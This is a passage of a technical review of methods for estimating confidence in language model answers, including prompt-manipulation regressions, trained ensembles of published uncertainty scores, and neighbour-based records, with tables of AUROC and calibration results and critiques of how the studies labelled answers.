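| Splitting the answer | A second model checks whether two parts of one answer contradict each other | "Normandy is located in Denmark. Normandy is located in Iceland." |

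Repeated sampling here uses three decoding methods. One answer comes from greedy decoding, three from random sampling, and one from beam search, which follows several partial answers at once and returns the most probable complete one. Pedapati and colleagues first asked a language model to paraphrase the passage, but it left parts out, so they used translation instead.

Some of the manipulations can change very little on some question sets. Splitting requires an answer of several sentences, but the prompts for three of the four question sets asked for fewer than five words, and the prompt for the fourth included very short sample answers. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have no passages, so the manipulations apply to the question itself. A one-sentence question has nothing to reorder, so reordering it presumably means asking the same question again.

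### From varied answers to a confidence

Each of the first five manipulations gives five answers, which yield two signals. One is the number of distinct meanings among the answers, counted with the two-way implication test from semantic entropy. The other is the average word overlap between pairs of answers, measured by Rouge. Splitting adds an eleventh and final signal, the highest probability of contradiction over several random splits.

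To follow the Normandy question to the end, suppose that reordering gives "Denmark" three times and "France" twice. The answers have two meanings. Of the ten possible pairs, four match exactly and six share no words, so the average overlap is 0.4. Suppose that repeating entities also produces two meanings. With made-up weights, a regression on these two signals could be

log-odds = −1 + 4 × (overlap after reordering) − 0.5 × (meanings after repetition)

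This gives log-odds of −1 + 1.6 − 1 = −0.4, or a confidence of 0.40. If all the answers had agreed under both manipulations, they would have been −1 + 4 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the confidence would have been 0.92.

Like semantic entropy, these signals don't depend on which answer the system shows, so the confidence is 0.40 whether it shows "France" or "Denmark". Adding the share of answers that agree with the one shown would be an obvious improvement and require no further queries.

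For the training labels, Pedapati and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct if its Rouge score against the reference answer was above 0.3. They trained the logistic regression on 1,000 labelled answers from each question set and tested it on the rest, about 6,800 to 9,600 answers per set.

### Results

The experiments on factual questions covered Llama 2 13B Chat, Google's Flan-UL2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test recall, and from SQuAD and the conversational dataset CoQA, which supply a passage. Three of the seven baselines used plain resampling to measure the number of meanings, word overlap and semantic entropy. Another three, by Lin and colleagues, were based on a graph of similarities between answers, and the last was average verbalized confidence. In the table, the first figure is the highest AUROC among the baselines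 and the second is the regression's AUROC.

| Question set | Llama 2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

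The regression outperformed the baselines in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.07 on average. The gain was smallest for GPT-4, at 0.035, because the baselines were already strong there. On news summaries written by two older models, the regression did better than the baselines for one model, but for the other it scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.60 and 0.59 from plain word overlap.

The regression's ECE on the factual questions was between 0.01 and 0.06, lower than every baseline's. Unlike the AUROC comparison, this one favours the regression, because it could learn the right scale from 1,000 labelled answers, and most of the baselines were not meant to be probabilities.

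Pedapati and colleagues also report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which averages accuracy over all cut-offs, much as Shrivastava and colleagues did. On the factual questions, most gains over the best baseline were between 0.01 and 0.11, with three ties and one small loss (Mistral on CoQA). The exception is Llama on SQuAD, where the AUARC rose from 0.37 to 0.68, which is hard to believe. If a model's accuracy is a, a perfect ranking has an AUARC of a(1 − ln a), so an AUARC of 0.68 requires an accuracy of at least 0.32. But the weakest baseline had an AUARC of 0.28 on the same task and ranked answers somewhat better than chance, which suggests that the accuracy was 0.28 or less and the highest possible AUARC was about 0.64. The 0.68 and the 0.28 were probably not calculated from the same answers with the same labels.

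### Which signals carried the weight

Pedapati and colleagues ranked the signals by the size of their fitted weights, ignoring weights below 0.0001. On TriviaQA and CoQA, word overlap under plain resampling ranked first for all four models. On Natural Questions, overlap after paraphrasing ranked first for three models, and the number of meanings after removing stop words ranked first for Flan-UL2. On SQuAD, overlap after reordering the sentences ranked first for every model. No signal based on splitting the answer ranked in the top four for any model or dataset.

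These rankings are only a rough guide. A count of meanings ranges from 1 to 5 and an overlap from 0 to 1, so equal weights don't mean equal influence. Fitting the model can also split weight between closely related signals almost at random.

SQuAD provides the clearest evidence that altering the prompt helps. For Flan-UL2, overlap after reordering the passage's sentences was the only signal with a weight above the cut-off, so the confidence model effectively used that signal alone. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the same overlap measure under plain resampling, and combining signals can't explain the difference. A model that gives a different answer when the sentences are reordered is probably relying on their order more than on their content, which resampling an unchanged passage can't reveal.

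On TriviaQA, the source of the gain is less clear. For Llama, the two signals with the largest weights were the number of meanings and the word overlap under resampling, which had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.76 as baselines. The regression reached 0.88. The two-signal formula would give a combined AUROC of only about 0.83 even if these signals were independent, and they are far from independent because they measure the same answers. The remaining signals may account for the difference, or the mixture of greedy, beam and random answers may be more informative than the baselines' samples. The labels could also have contributed. A regression on the resampling signals alone would help to identify the source, but the baselines don't include one.

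Adding the words of the prompt as up to 256 extra inputs barely improved the results and sometimes made them worse, which Pedapati and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

### From one language model to another

Since the important signals were similar across models, Pedapati and colleagues tried each regression on the answers of the other models. These are the AUROCs on Natural Questions:

| Trained on answers from | Llama 2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
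|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Using a regression trained on another model lowers performance by at most 0.03 for any model's answers. Every regression does poorly on Mistral, whose answers are harder to rank, which explains why Pedapati and colleagues found that the regression trained on Mistral does better on other models than on Mistral itself. They suggest that one "universal" confidence model might work for many language models on a given question set.

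A logistic regression trained on one model's answers may still rank another model's answers well, but its confidences can be miscalibrated because its constant term reflects the first model's accuracy. Suppose the regression is trained on answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, then scores answers from one that is right 40% of the time. If the signals behave alike in both, its odds are too high by a factor of (0.7/0.3) / (0.4/0.6) = 3.5, and an answer with a true probability of 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.78. Pedapati and colleagues judged transfer by AUROC and AUARC, which don't measure this kind of error. A small labelled sample from the new model would be enough to refit the constant.

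They did not test transfer between question sets, which they expected to be harder. The weights also suggest this, because a regression that relies on reordering the sentences of a passage would have little information about questions that come without one.

### The Rouge threshold

The cut-off of 0.3 matters more here than it would for most signals, because five of the eleven signals are themselves Rouge scores. If a model wraps its answers in extra words, they will tend to share less wording with a short reference, and its repeated answers will tend to share less with each other. A regression can then predict the label partly from how wordy the answers are. The prompts demand very short answers, which should limit this effect, but Pedapati and colleagues checked their results against another grader only for the summaries. In that check, GPT-4 scored the similarity and the overall findings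 stayed the same.

Kamath and colleagues had earlier examined 100 confident answers on TriviaQA that strict matching marked wrong, and found that 62% were acceptable alternatives or differed from the reference only in where the answer span began or ended.

Later work has greatly strengthened the case against word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated existing detection methods using a language model as grader, after a human study had shown that its grades were closer to people's judgement than Rouge was. Many methods that scored well under Rouge scored substantially lower under the new grades. For a Mistral model, the AUROCs under the two kinds of label correlated at only 0.55 across methods and question sets, and only semantic entropy stayed fairly stable. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that a researcher could move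 a preferred method up the ranking just by choosing a correctness measure that favours it.

The choice of labeling method can also change calibration while barely affecting how well a signal ranks answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) graded answers to 790 questions in two ways. Word overlap marked 25.9% as correct and left another 36.5% ambiguous, while a small Llama model accepted 54.6%. The AUROC of the signal being tested only moved from 0.571 to 0.599. But a confidence model trained on the word-overlap labels would report far lower probabilities than one trained on the Llama labels.

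### The cost in queries

Five manipulations with five answers each produce 25 answers per question. At the rate Cao and colleagues measured for semantic entropy, generating and comparing them would add 12 to 16 times the time needed to generate the original answer, not counting any translation.

Pedapati and colleagues found that using three answers per manipulation instead of five lowered the AUROC on the factual questions by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.03. When they allowed all methods the same number of queries, no baseline's AUROC changed by more than 0.01, and the regression still outperformed the baselines. More samples of the same kind therefore barely helped the baselines, as one would expect of signals that share most of their errors. The regression also needs labelled answers, though this is a smaller burden. Training on 250 of them instead of 1,000 lowered the AUROC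 by about 0.03 on average.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, class the method among those that derive confidence from the similarity of a model's answers. Later studies also train a small model, but they use different labels and inputs. Many now take their labels from a language model. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o on the grounds that string matching is unreliable. Later ensembles also take most of their inputs from scores that other researchers had already published. These include token probabilities, where a service provides them, which require far less computation than generating 25 answers.

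## Trained ensembles of published scores: the CVS Health studies

A confidence model can use the many uncertainty signals that researchers have already published. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) put ten of these signals on a common scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a weight to each. They worked at CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, and released the signals in a free software package called uqlm.

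Five of the ten signals compare the model's answer with 15 more answers sampled at temperature 1. They are the exact-match rate, the probability that two answers don't contradict each other, semantic entropy (reversed, so that high values mean agreement) and two measures of similarity in meaning. Another two are the length-normalised sequence probability and the lowest token probability. The last three come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash acting as judges. Each reads the question and the answer and rates, from 0 to 100, the chance that the answer is correct.

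The idea of averaging such scores goes back to BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, built without any labelled answers. It has only two signals. The first is consistency, O. The system samples five more answers and gives each one a score against the original:

0.8 × (probability of no contradiction) + 0.2 × (1 for an exact match, otherwise 0)

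O is the average of the five scores. For the second signal, S, the model answers two multiple-choice questions about its own answer, scoring 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". Chen and Mueller chose this format because the model nearly always gave a number above 90 when they asked for one between 0 and 100. The confidence is then

C = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S

In the Gomez example, suppose the five samples are "John Astin" twice, "It was John Astin" once and "Ted Cassidy" twice. If the contradiction scores are perfect, O = (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.56. If the model rates its answer "correct" once and "not sure" once, S is 0.75 and C is 0.62.

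With these weights, the self-check can do little to catch wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, which is what Chen and Mueller hoped it would do. Five identical samples give a confidence of 0.70 even if the model then calls its answer incorrect both times.

BSDetector uses the same weights for every model and subject. Bouchard and Chauhan instead chose the weights that gave the highest AUROC on graded answers. They tested four models on 1,000 questions from each of six sets, always fitting the weights on four fifths of the answers and testing on the rest. The weighted average beat all of its components in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, including seven of the eight that used open factual questions (PopQA and NQ-Open).

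An output-only signal was the best single signal in 11 of the 24 cases, a judge in 8 and a token-probability signal in 5. Someone without labelled answers could not have known which to use.

Mixing different kinds of signal helps because one kind can fail where another works. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave virtually the same answer every time, and its output-only signals performed close to chance. The length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.93 on the same answers. Sampling more answers didn't help in this case, though it usually did. For GPT-4o on commonsense questions, the AUROCs of the output-only signals rose from between 0.54 and 0.57 with one extra answer to between 0.75 and 0.80 with 15.

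### The 2026 study

The first study used a single combiner and tested it only on questions from the same source as its training data. Chauhan and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers from the first study, tested trained ensembles with other combiners, fewer labels and different questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Five of the nine datasets have 1,000 short-answer questions each. SimpleQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, DROP tests reading comprehension, and the other two contain maths problems. Two more datasets contain programming problems, which the main test pools into one dataset. For the last two, the models wrote paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms, and the confidence model scored each claim separately. This makes eight settings for each of the four models, or 32 in total.

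For short answers, the ensembles combine 19 signals. Some use only token probabilities from the original answer, some compare it with ten sampled answers, and some, such as CoCoA, do both. The ensembles no longer use external judges, and the model that wrote the answer supplies P(True) and verbalized confidence. Chauhan and colleagues trained a tuned weighted average, a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on 70% of the answers and tested them on the other 30%. They did this for 25 random splits and averaged the results.

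Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers against the references. To check its grades, two people labelled 400 answers, half of which Gemini had marked correct and half wrong. They agreed with each other on 97.5% of the answers. One agreed with Gemini on 98.8% and the other on 96.2%. The grades showed no sign of favouring Gemini's own answers over GPT-4o's.

This is much better evidence than most studies offer for their labels, but it is less reassuring where errors are rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, which leaves about 70 wrong answers in 1,000. If only 2% of the answers marked correct were wrong, there would be about 19 more errors. The people who checked the labels also used the same reference answers as the grader, so their check couldn't reveal mistakes in the references.

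### How much the ensembles gained

The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of the 32 settings. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash on one of the maths sets and GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, and both differences were under 0.01.

The gains were modest. On the five short-answer sets they were often between 0.01 and 0.05, and the largest, 0.066, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths. The average gain on the two factual sets was 0.02. For claims about rivers and mushrooms, the ensembles did better in all eight settings, by 0.01 to 0.04, but the best ensemble reached an AUROC of only 0.74.

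An improvement of this size is still useful. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.874. So among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the share in which the wrong answer ranks higher fell from 16.2% to 12.6%, a drop of more than a fifth.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on restricted sets of signals. One set had only the six token-probability signals from the original answer, and another had only output-only signals. These are the average AUROCs over the 20 combinations of model and short-answer set:

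| Signals available | Best single signal | Best ensemble | Average gain | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.007 | 11 of 20 |
| Output-only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.028 | 19 of 20 |
| All | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.031 | 18 of 20 |

In the model of equally good signals, the small gain from combining the six token-probability signals would imply a correlation of about 0.9 between each pair. Combining output-only signals can help more, because exact matching, contradiction and semantic grouping make different mistakes when comparing the same sampled answers.

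Chauhan and colleagues conclude that output-only ensembles are nearly as effective as full ones. This holds for factual questions, where the full ensemble scored only 0.01 higher on average, but the gap was 0.05 on maths, and 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one maths set. Much of that 0.12 probably comes from P(True), which alone scored 0.86 on that set, compared with 0.785 for the whole output-only ensemble.

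The full ensemble also takes more computation than a signal calculated from the original answer. It requires ten more answers, up to 55 comparisons between answers, and the model's judgement of its own answer. For GPT-4o on one of the maths sets, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.839 for a token-probability signal that requires almost no extra computation.

### When token probabilities carry no information

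On SimpleQA, a signal's usefulness depends heavily on the model. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the best single signal, followed by that of the best ensemble.

| Model | Accuracy | Token-probability | Output-only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.781 → 0.783 | 0.778 → 0.778 | 0.784 → 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.842 → 0.852 | 0.840 → 0.856 | 0.838 → 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.611 → 0.611 | 0.816 → 0.823 | 0.817 → 0.832 |
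| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.542 → 0.539 | 0.845 → 0.851 | 0.845 → 0.863 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best token-probability signal was barely better than guessing, and combining all six did not improve on it. All six had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46, exactly the share of answers that were wrong, which suggests that the model gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, whether it was right or wrong. If so, the signals give a combiner almost nothing it can use to separate right answers from wrong ones.

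Token probabilities work well for GPT-4o on the same questions, so the questions don't explain the poor results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4o, the token-probability and output-only ensembles each reach about 0.85, and the full ensemble reaches 0.874. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full ensemble still does slightly better than the output-only one, but this doesn't show that the six signals are useful in combination, because the full ensemble also adds P(True), which scored 0.74 on these answers, and several signals that mix probabilities with sampling.

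Differences of less than about 0.01 between these columns mean little. For GPT-4o, the best signal in the full set scored 0.838, even though that set includes the token-probability signal that scored 0.842, so the two figures can't have come from the same answers and splits. The same problem affects a surprising result on HotpotQA, where the output-only ensemble for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.857 and the full ensemble only 0.822. The best single signal also scored higher in the smaller set, at 0.828 against 0.818, so part of the gap probably has nothing to do with the ensembles.

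### Whether the comparison was fair

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single signal by its AUROC on the test answers. They point out that this favours the single signals, since nobody can choose that way in practice. But their main result also uses the best of the four combiners in each setting, and they describe no rule for choosing it in advance, so the combiners benefit from hindsight too.

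Their detailed results are enough to remove this advantage from the ensembles by using the same combiner in every setting. The table compares each combiner with the best single signal in all 32 settings, using AUROCs rounded to two decimals, and also gives the combiner's calibration.

| Combiner | Ahead | Level | Behind | Average gain, short answers | Average ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
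| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Boosted trees | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The main result holds when logistic regression is the only combiner. Logistic regression beats the best single signal in 25 settings and loses to it in two, even though that signal is still chosen with hindsight from up to 19. The gain is smaller, however, and on short answers it falls from 0.03 with the best of four combiners to 0.02 with logistic regression. Boosted trees are a worse choice, losing to the best single signal in seven settings.

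The reported confidence intervals, typically ±0.01 to ±0.02, also understate the uncertainty for new questions, because they measure only the variation over 25 splits of the same 1,000 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about 60 HotpotQA questions wrong, and with so few errors the standard error of an AUROC is roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Comparing two scores on the same answers cancels some of this uncertainty, but a gain of 0.01 in a single setting is still weak evidence. The consistency of the gains across settings is stronger evidence than any single gain.

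For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the best trained ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for CoCoA, the best single signal. Unlike the ensemble, CoCoA needs no labels.

### Calibration depends on the combiner

Chauhan and colleagues report that the best ensemble's ECE never exceeded 0.06. This holds for the random forest in every setting, but not for the other three combiners. The weighted average's ECE reached 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, where only 31% of the answers were correct.

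The weighted average is poorly calibrated because its weights are tuned for AUROC, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. If most of its inputs are near 0.9 for a model that is usually wrong, the average will be too high. Logistic regression can correct this with its constant term, and Platt scaling would probably fix most of the weighted average's miscalibration too.

A signal with a low ECE can still rank answers poorly. One similarity signal for Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths had an ECE of 0.02, lower than any ensemble's, but an AUROC of only 0.64. The random forest's ECE of 0.05 on SimpleQA for the same model is more impressive, because most single signals there had an ECE above 0.5.

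### How many labelled answers it takes

Some ensembles beat the best single signal with only 100 labelled answers. Logistic regression usually levelled off early, but on one maths set it kept improving up to 400 or 500 labels. More labels didn't always help boosted trees. On claims about rivers, their AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the training set grew from 20% of the data to 70%.

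The total number of labelled answers can be misleading, because what a confidence model can learn is limited by the number of answers of the rarer kind, whether correct or incorrect. A hundred HotpotQA answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro contain about six errors, and a hundred SimpleQA answers from GPT-4o mini contain about eight correct ones. When a language model is rarely wrong, the number of labelled errors is a better measure of how much training data is available than the total number of labels.

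Chauhan and colleagues argue that an ensemble requires hardly any extra labelling, since choosing the best single signal also requires labelled answers. This is a good argument for anyone who already computes several signals, but it applies less to someone who would otherwise use a token-probability signal and skip the sampling.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, also found that 100 labelled answers can be enough. They combined 19 signals for Llama 3 8B and the 16 that were available for GPT-4o mini. Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how accuracy improves as one discards the least confident answers. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so the figures are not comparable with AUROCs. These are some of the results on TriviaQA:

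| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Plain average of the raw signals | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Plain average after standardising | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Linear model after calibrating each signal | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Single decision tree after calibrating each signal | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Standardising a signal means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which requires no labels. Bakman and colleagues calibrated the signals with isotonic regression, which turns each score into a probability while keeping the scores in order.

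The best method differed between the two language models. Bakman and colleagues tried 17 versions, so the highest figure in each column overstates what a method chosen in advance would be expected to achieve. The linear model gained 0.04 for Llama and nothing for GPT-4o mini, where the plain average did much better. The linear model had 16 weights to fit from 100 answers, and errors in those weights may have lowered its score more than the fitting raised it. On maths problems, it gained 0.03 for both language models.

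The combination relied on more than the 100 labels, because two of the signals for Llama and one for GPT-4o mini are themselves small networks trained on labelled answers. But when Bakman and colleagues left these networks out, combining the remaining signals still beat the best of those signals alone.

A single decision tree was by far the worst of the trained combiners that Bakman and colleagues tested, but a random forest was among the best for Chauhan and colleagues, who suggest that averaging over many trees explains the difference. The forest was also trained on up to 700 labelled answers, seven times as many as the single tree.

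### Using an ensemble on other questions

In the transfer test, Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and applied them to another in the same domain. They tested both directions between the two factual sets, between the two maths sets, and between rivers and mushrooms, but only one direction for programming. This gave 28 cases across the four models.

The best transferred ensemble scored at most 0.03 AUROC below the best ensemble trained on the target dataset, and in 13 cases it scored no lower. It still beat the best single signal in 23 cases, tied in two, and trailed by 0.01 or 0.02 in three. Some transfers were easy. For example, the prompts about rivers and mushrooms were identical except for the name of the river or mushroom.

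Transfer between HotpotQA and SimpleQA is a harder test, because GPT-4o answers 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 27% of SimpleQA questions. The constant term of a logistic regression trained on one dataset would be wrong for the other, as it would after a move between language models. Even if nothing else changed, a regression trained on HotpotQA would give a confidence of 0.97 to a SimpleQA answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct. Chauhan and colleagues measured transfer only by AUROC, so their low ECEs apply only to ensembles trained and tested on the same dataset.

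Even a system that needs only a cut-off, not a probability, can miss its target when the cut-off was set on a different kind of question. Bakman and colleagues set each signal's cut-off to catch a chosen share of the wrong answers on one question set, then measured how far the share it caught on TriviaQA was from that target. For GPT-4o mini, the average error for semantic entropy stayed at or below 0.06 whether the cut-off came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or maths problems. For LARS, a small network trained on the question, the answer and its token probabilities, the average error was 0.05 with the cut-off from TriviaQA, 0.13 with the one from Natural Questions and 0.29 with the one from maths problems.

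Differences in accuracy can't explain these errors, because the measure is calculated only from wrong answers. LARS's scores for wrong answers must have differed between question sets. An ensemble could have the same problem when its inputs shift, but Bakman and colleagues tested cut-offs only for individual signals.

Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between domains, such as from maths to factual questions, or between language models. They also did not test open-weight models, which would provide internal signals as well. Pedapati and colleagues found that their regressions lost little when moved between models, but all of their signals were output-only. Token probabilities are likely to transfer less well. A regression trained on GPT-4o's SimpleQA answers could reasonably give them a large weight, which would add mostly noise if applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

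## Adding the model's record on similar questions: the Layer 6 study

The signals in the earlier studies all come from a single question and the language model's answers to it. A confidence model can also use the language model's record on similar questions. If GPT-4.1 got most earlier questions about cartoon voices wrong, its next answer on the subject deserves less confidence, even when all its samples agree. In Bayes' rule, this record sets separate prior odds for each kind of question.

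In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) built a confidence model on this idea at Layer 6 AI and TD Insurance. They designed it to need only the text of a language model's answers so that it would work with commercial models.

### From a question to a confidence

The method divides a set of graded answers from the language model into a training set and a reference set. It fits the confidence model on the training set and uses the reference set as the record in which it looks up similar questions. The two sets must be separate, because otherwise the nearest match to a training question would be that question itself, and the confidence model would receive as input the label it is supposed to predict.

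An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, q′) = φ(q) · φ(q′) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(q′)‖)

For each new question, the system finds the 20 most similar questions in the reference set and computes 44 inputs from them. These are the 20 labels (1 if the language model answered correctly, 0 if not), the 20 similarities, and the average and standard deviation of each list. The standard deviation of the labels adds no information because it follows from their average (10 correct answers out of 20 always give 0.51), but including it lets a logistic regression respond to the average along a curve instead of a straight line.

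Mbacke and colleagues picked reference questions that differ from each other as much as possible, but this worked only slightly better than picking at random. They don't name the embedding model or give the sizes of the two sets, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

The other inputs are existing uncertainty signals. One is P(True), which here means asking the model for the probability that its answer is correct, so it is a form of verbalized confidence. The other four are semantic scores: semantic entropy, two graph measures by Lin and colleagues, and an entropy that allows for partial similarity. All four measure how much 20 answers sampled at temperature 1 differ in meaning, and they start from the same table of which answer implies which, so they overlap heavily. For GPT-4.1, the AUROCs of two of them differed by at most 0.001 on every dataset.

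The Gomez question shows how the parts fit together, again with made-up numbers. The model's greedy answer is "John Astin", and it puts the probability that this is right at 0.95. Of the 20 samples, 14 name Astin and 6 name Cassidy, so semantic entropy is 0.61. The 20 nearest reference questions are mostly about who voiced which cartoon character, and the model answered 8 of them correctly, an average of 0.40. A logistic regression that used only these three inputs might be

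log-odds = −1 + 1 × P(True) − 1.5 × (semantic entropy) + 2 × (neighbour accuracy)

This gives −1 + 0.95 − 0.92 + 0.80 = −0.17, or a confidence of 0.46. If the model had answered 18 of the 20 neighbours correctly, the confidence would have been 0.70.

P(True) is the only input that depends on which answer the system shows. The share of samples that agree with that answer would have been a useful addition, as it would have been to the method of Pedapati and colleagues.

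Mbacke and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on these inputs. The logistic regression had a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The random forest can learn, for example, to use a neighbour's label only when the neighbour is very similar. They chose the penalty and the forest's settings by cross-validation, applied temperature scaling on held-out answers, and kept whichever classifier had the higher AUROC.

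### The results

The tests used three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four datasets. SimpleQA (4,326 questions) and Natural Questions (10,000) ask for short factual answers. SciQ, on science, and CommonSenseQA are multiple-choice sets with 8,000 questions each. These are the results for the full-size GPT-4.1, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, best semantic score | AUROC, combined | ECE, P(True) | ECE, P(True) after temperature scaling | ECE, combined |
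|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CommonSenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

P(True) is much better than the other signal on the two multiple-choice sets and much worse on SimpleQA. The combination does at least slightly better than both on every dataset. Across all three model sizes, it beat the best single signal in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.032 on average, which is almost the same gain as in the CVS Health study. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, where the combination scored 0.786, compared with 0.790 for the best semantic score.

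Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, gave similar results. The AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.796 on Natural Questions, from 0.778 to 0.787 on SimpleQA and from 0.853 to 0.857 on SciQ. On SimpleQA, the ECE fell from 0.336 with P(True) to 0.027.

The gain of 0.013 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.02. Calibration on the same test improved far more. Training improves calibration because it penalises the gap between confidence and outcome. A classifier that assigns 0.9 confidence to answers that are right 40% of the time can reduce its loss just by lowering that confidence.

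Temperature scaling alone achieves most of this reduction on the other three datasets. It probably fails on SimpleQA because the model's answers there are usually wrong and its confidence is usually high, and temperature scaling can't bring a high confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling can, but Mbacke and colleagues didn't try it, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.183 to 0.040 required any extra signals.

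### How much the neighbours contribute

Mbacke and colleagues tested the method with a single answer per question by removing the semantic scores and keeping only P(True) and the neighbours. The table shows this version's gain in AUROC over P(True) alone.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | +0.035 | +0.009 | +0.018 |
| Natural Questions | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
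| SciQ | −0.001 | +0.021 | +0.009 |
| CommonSenseQA | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |

For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, removing the semantic scores lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.667. The neighbours' gain of 0.035 is the largest in the table, but P(True) was very weak there. The result is also far below the 0.769 that one semantic score achieved alone. Nearly all the ranking ability on SimpleQA therefore comes from the sampled answers.

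The neighbours help most consistently on Natural Questions, where they add about 0.02 to the AUROC for every model. The full combination also had its largest gain for GPT-4.1 there, at 0.059, and the random forest beat logistic regression for all three sizes. But the neighbours may not account for most of the 0.059. If P(True) and the best semantic score had a correlation of 0.3 within each class, the two-signal formula would give an AUROC of 0.756 for those two signals alone, which is 0.041 above P(True). Testing the full set of signals without the neighbours would settle this, but the study doesn't include that test.

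Gains should be small when all the questions come from one dataset. Suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of question, and the model gets 50% of one kind right and 30% of the other. Knowing the kind of every question would give an AUROC of only 0.60. Estimating the accuracy from 20 neighbours adds a random error of about 0.1 to each estimate and lowers the AUROC to about 0.58. The record should help more in a system that receives a mix of easy and hard questions, but Mbacke and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset separately.

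Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, instead put five similar questions, with the model's answers and whether each was correct, into the prompt of a second language model that judged the new answer. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.725 to 0.796 for answers by Gemma 3 27B. With a smaller judge, both scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Evidently, it takes a capable model to extract the useful information from raw examples.

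### Which answers chose the classifier

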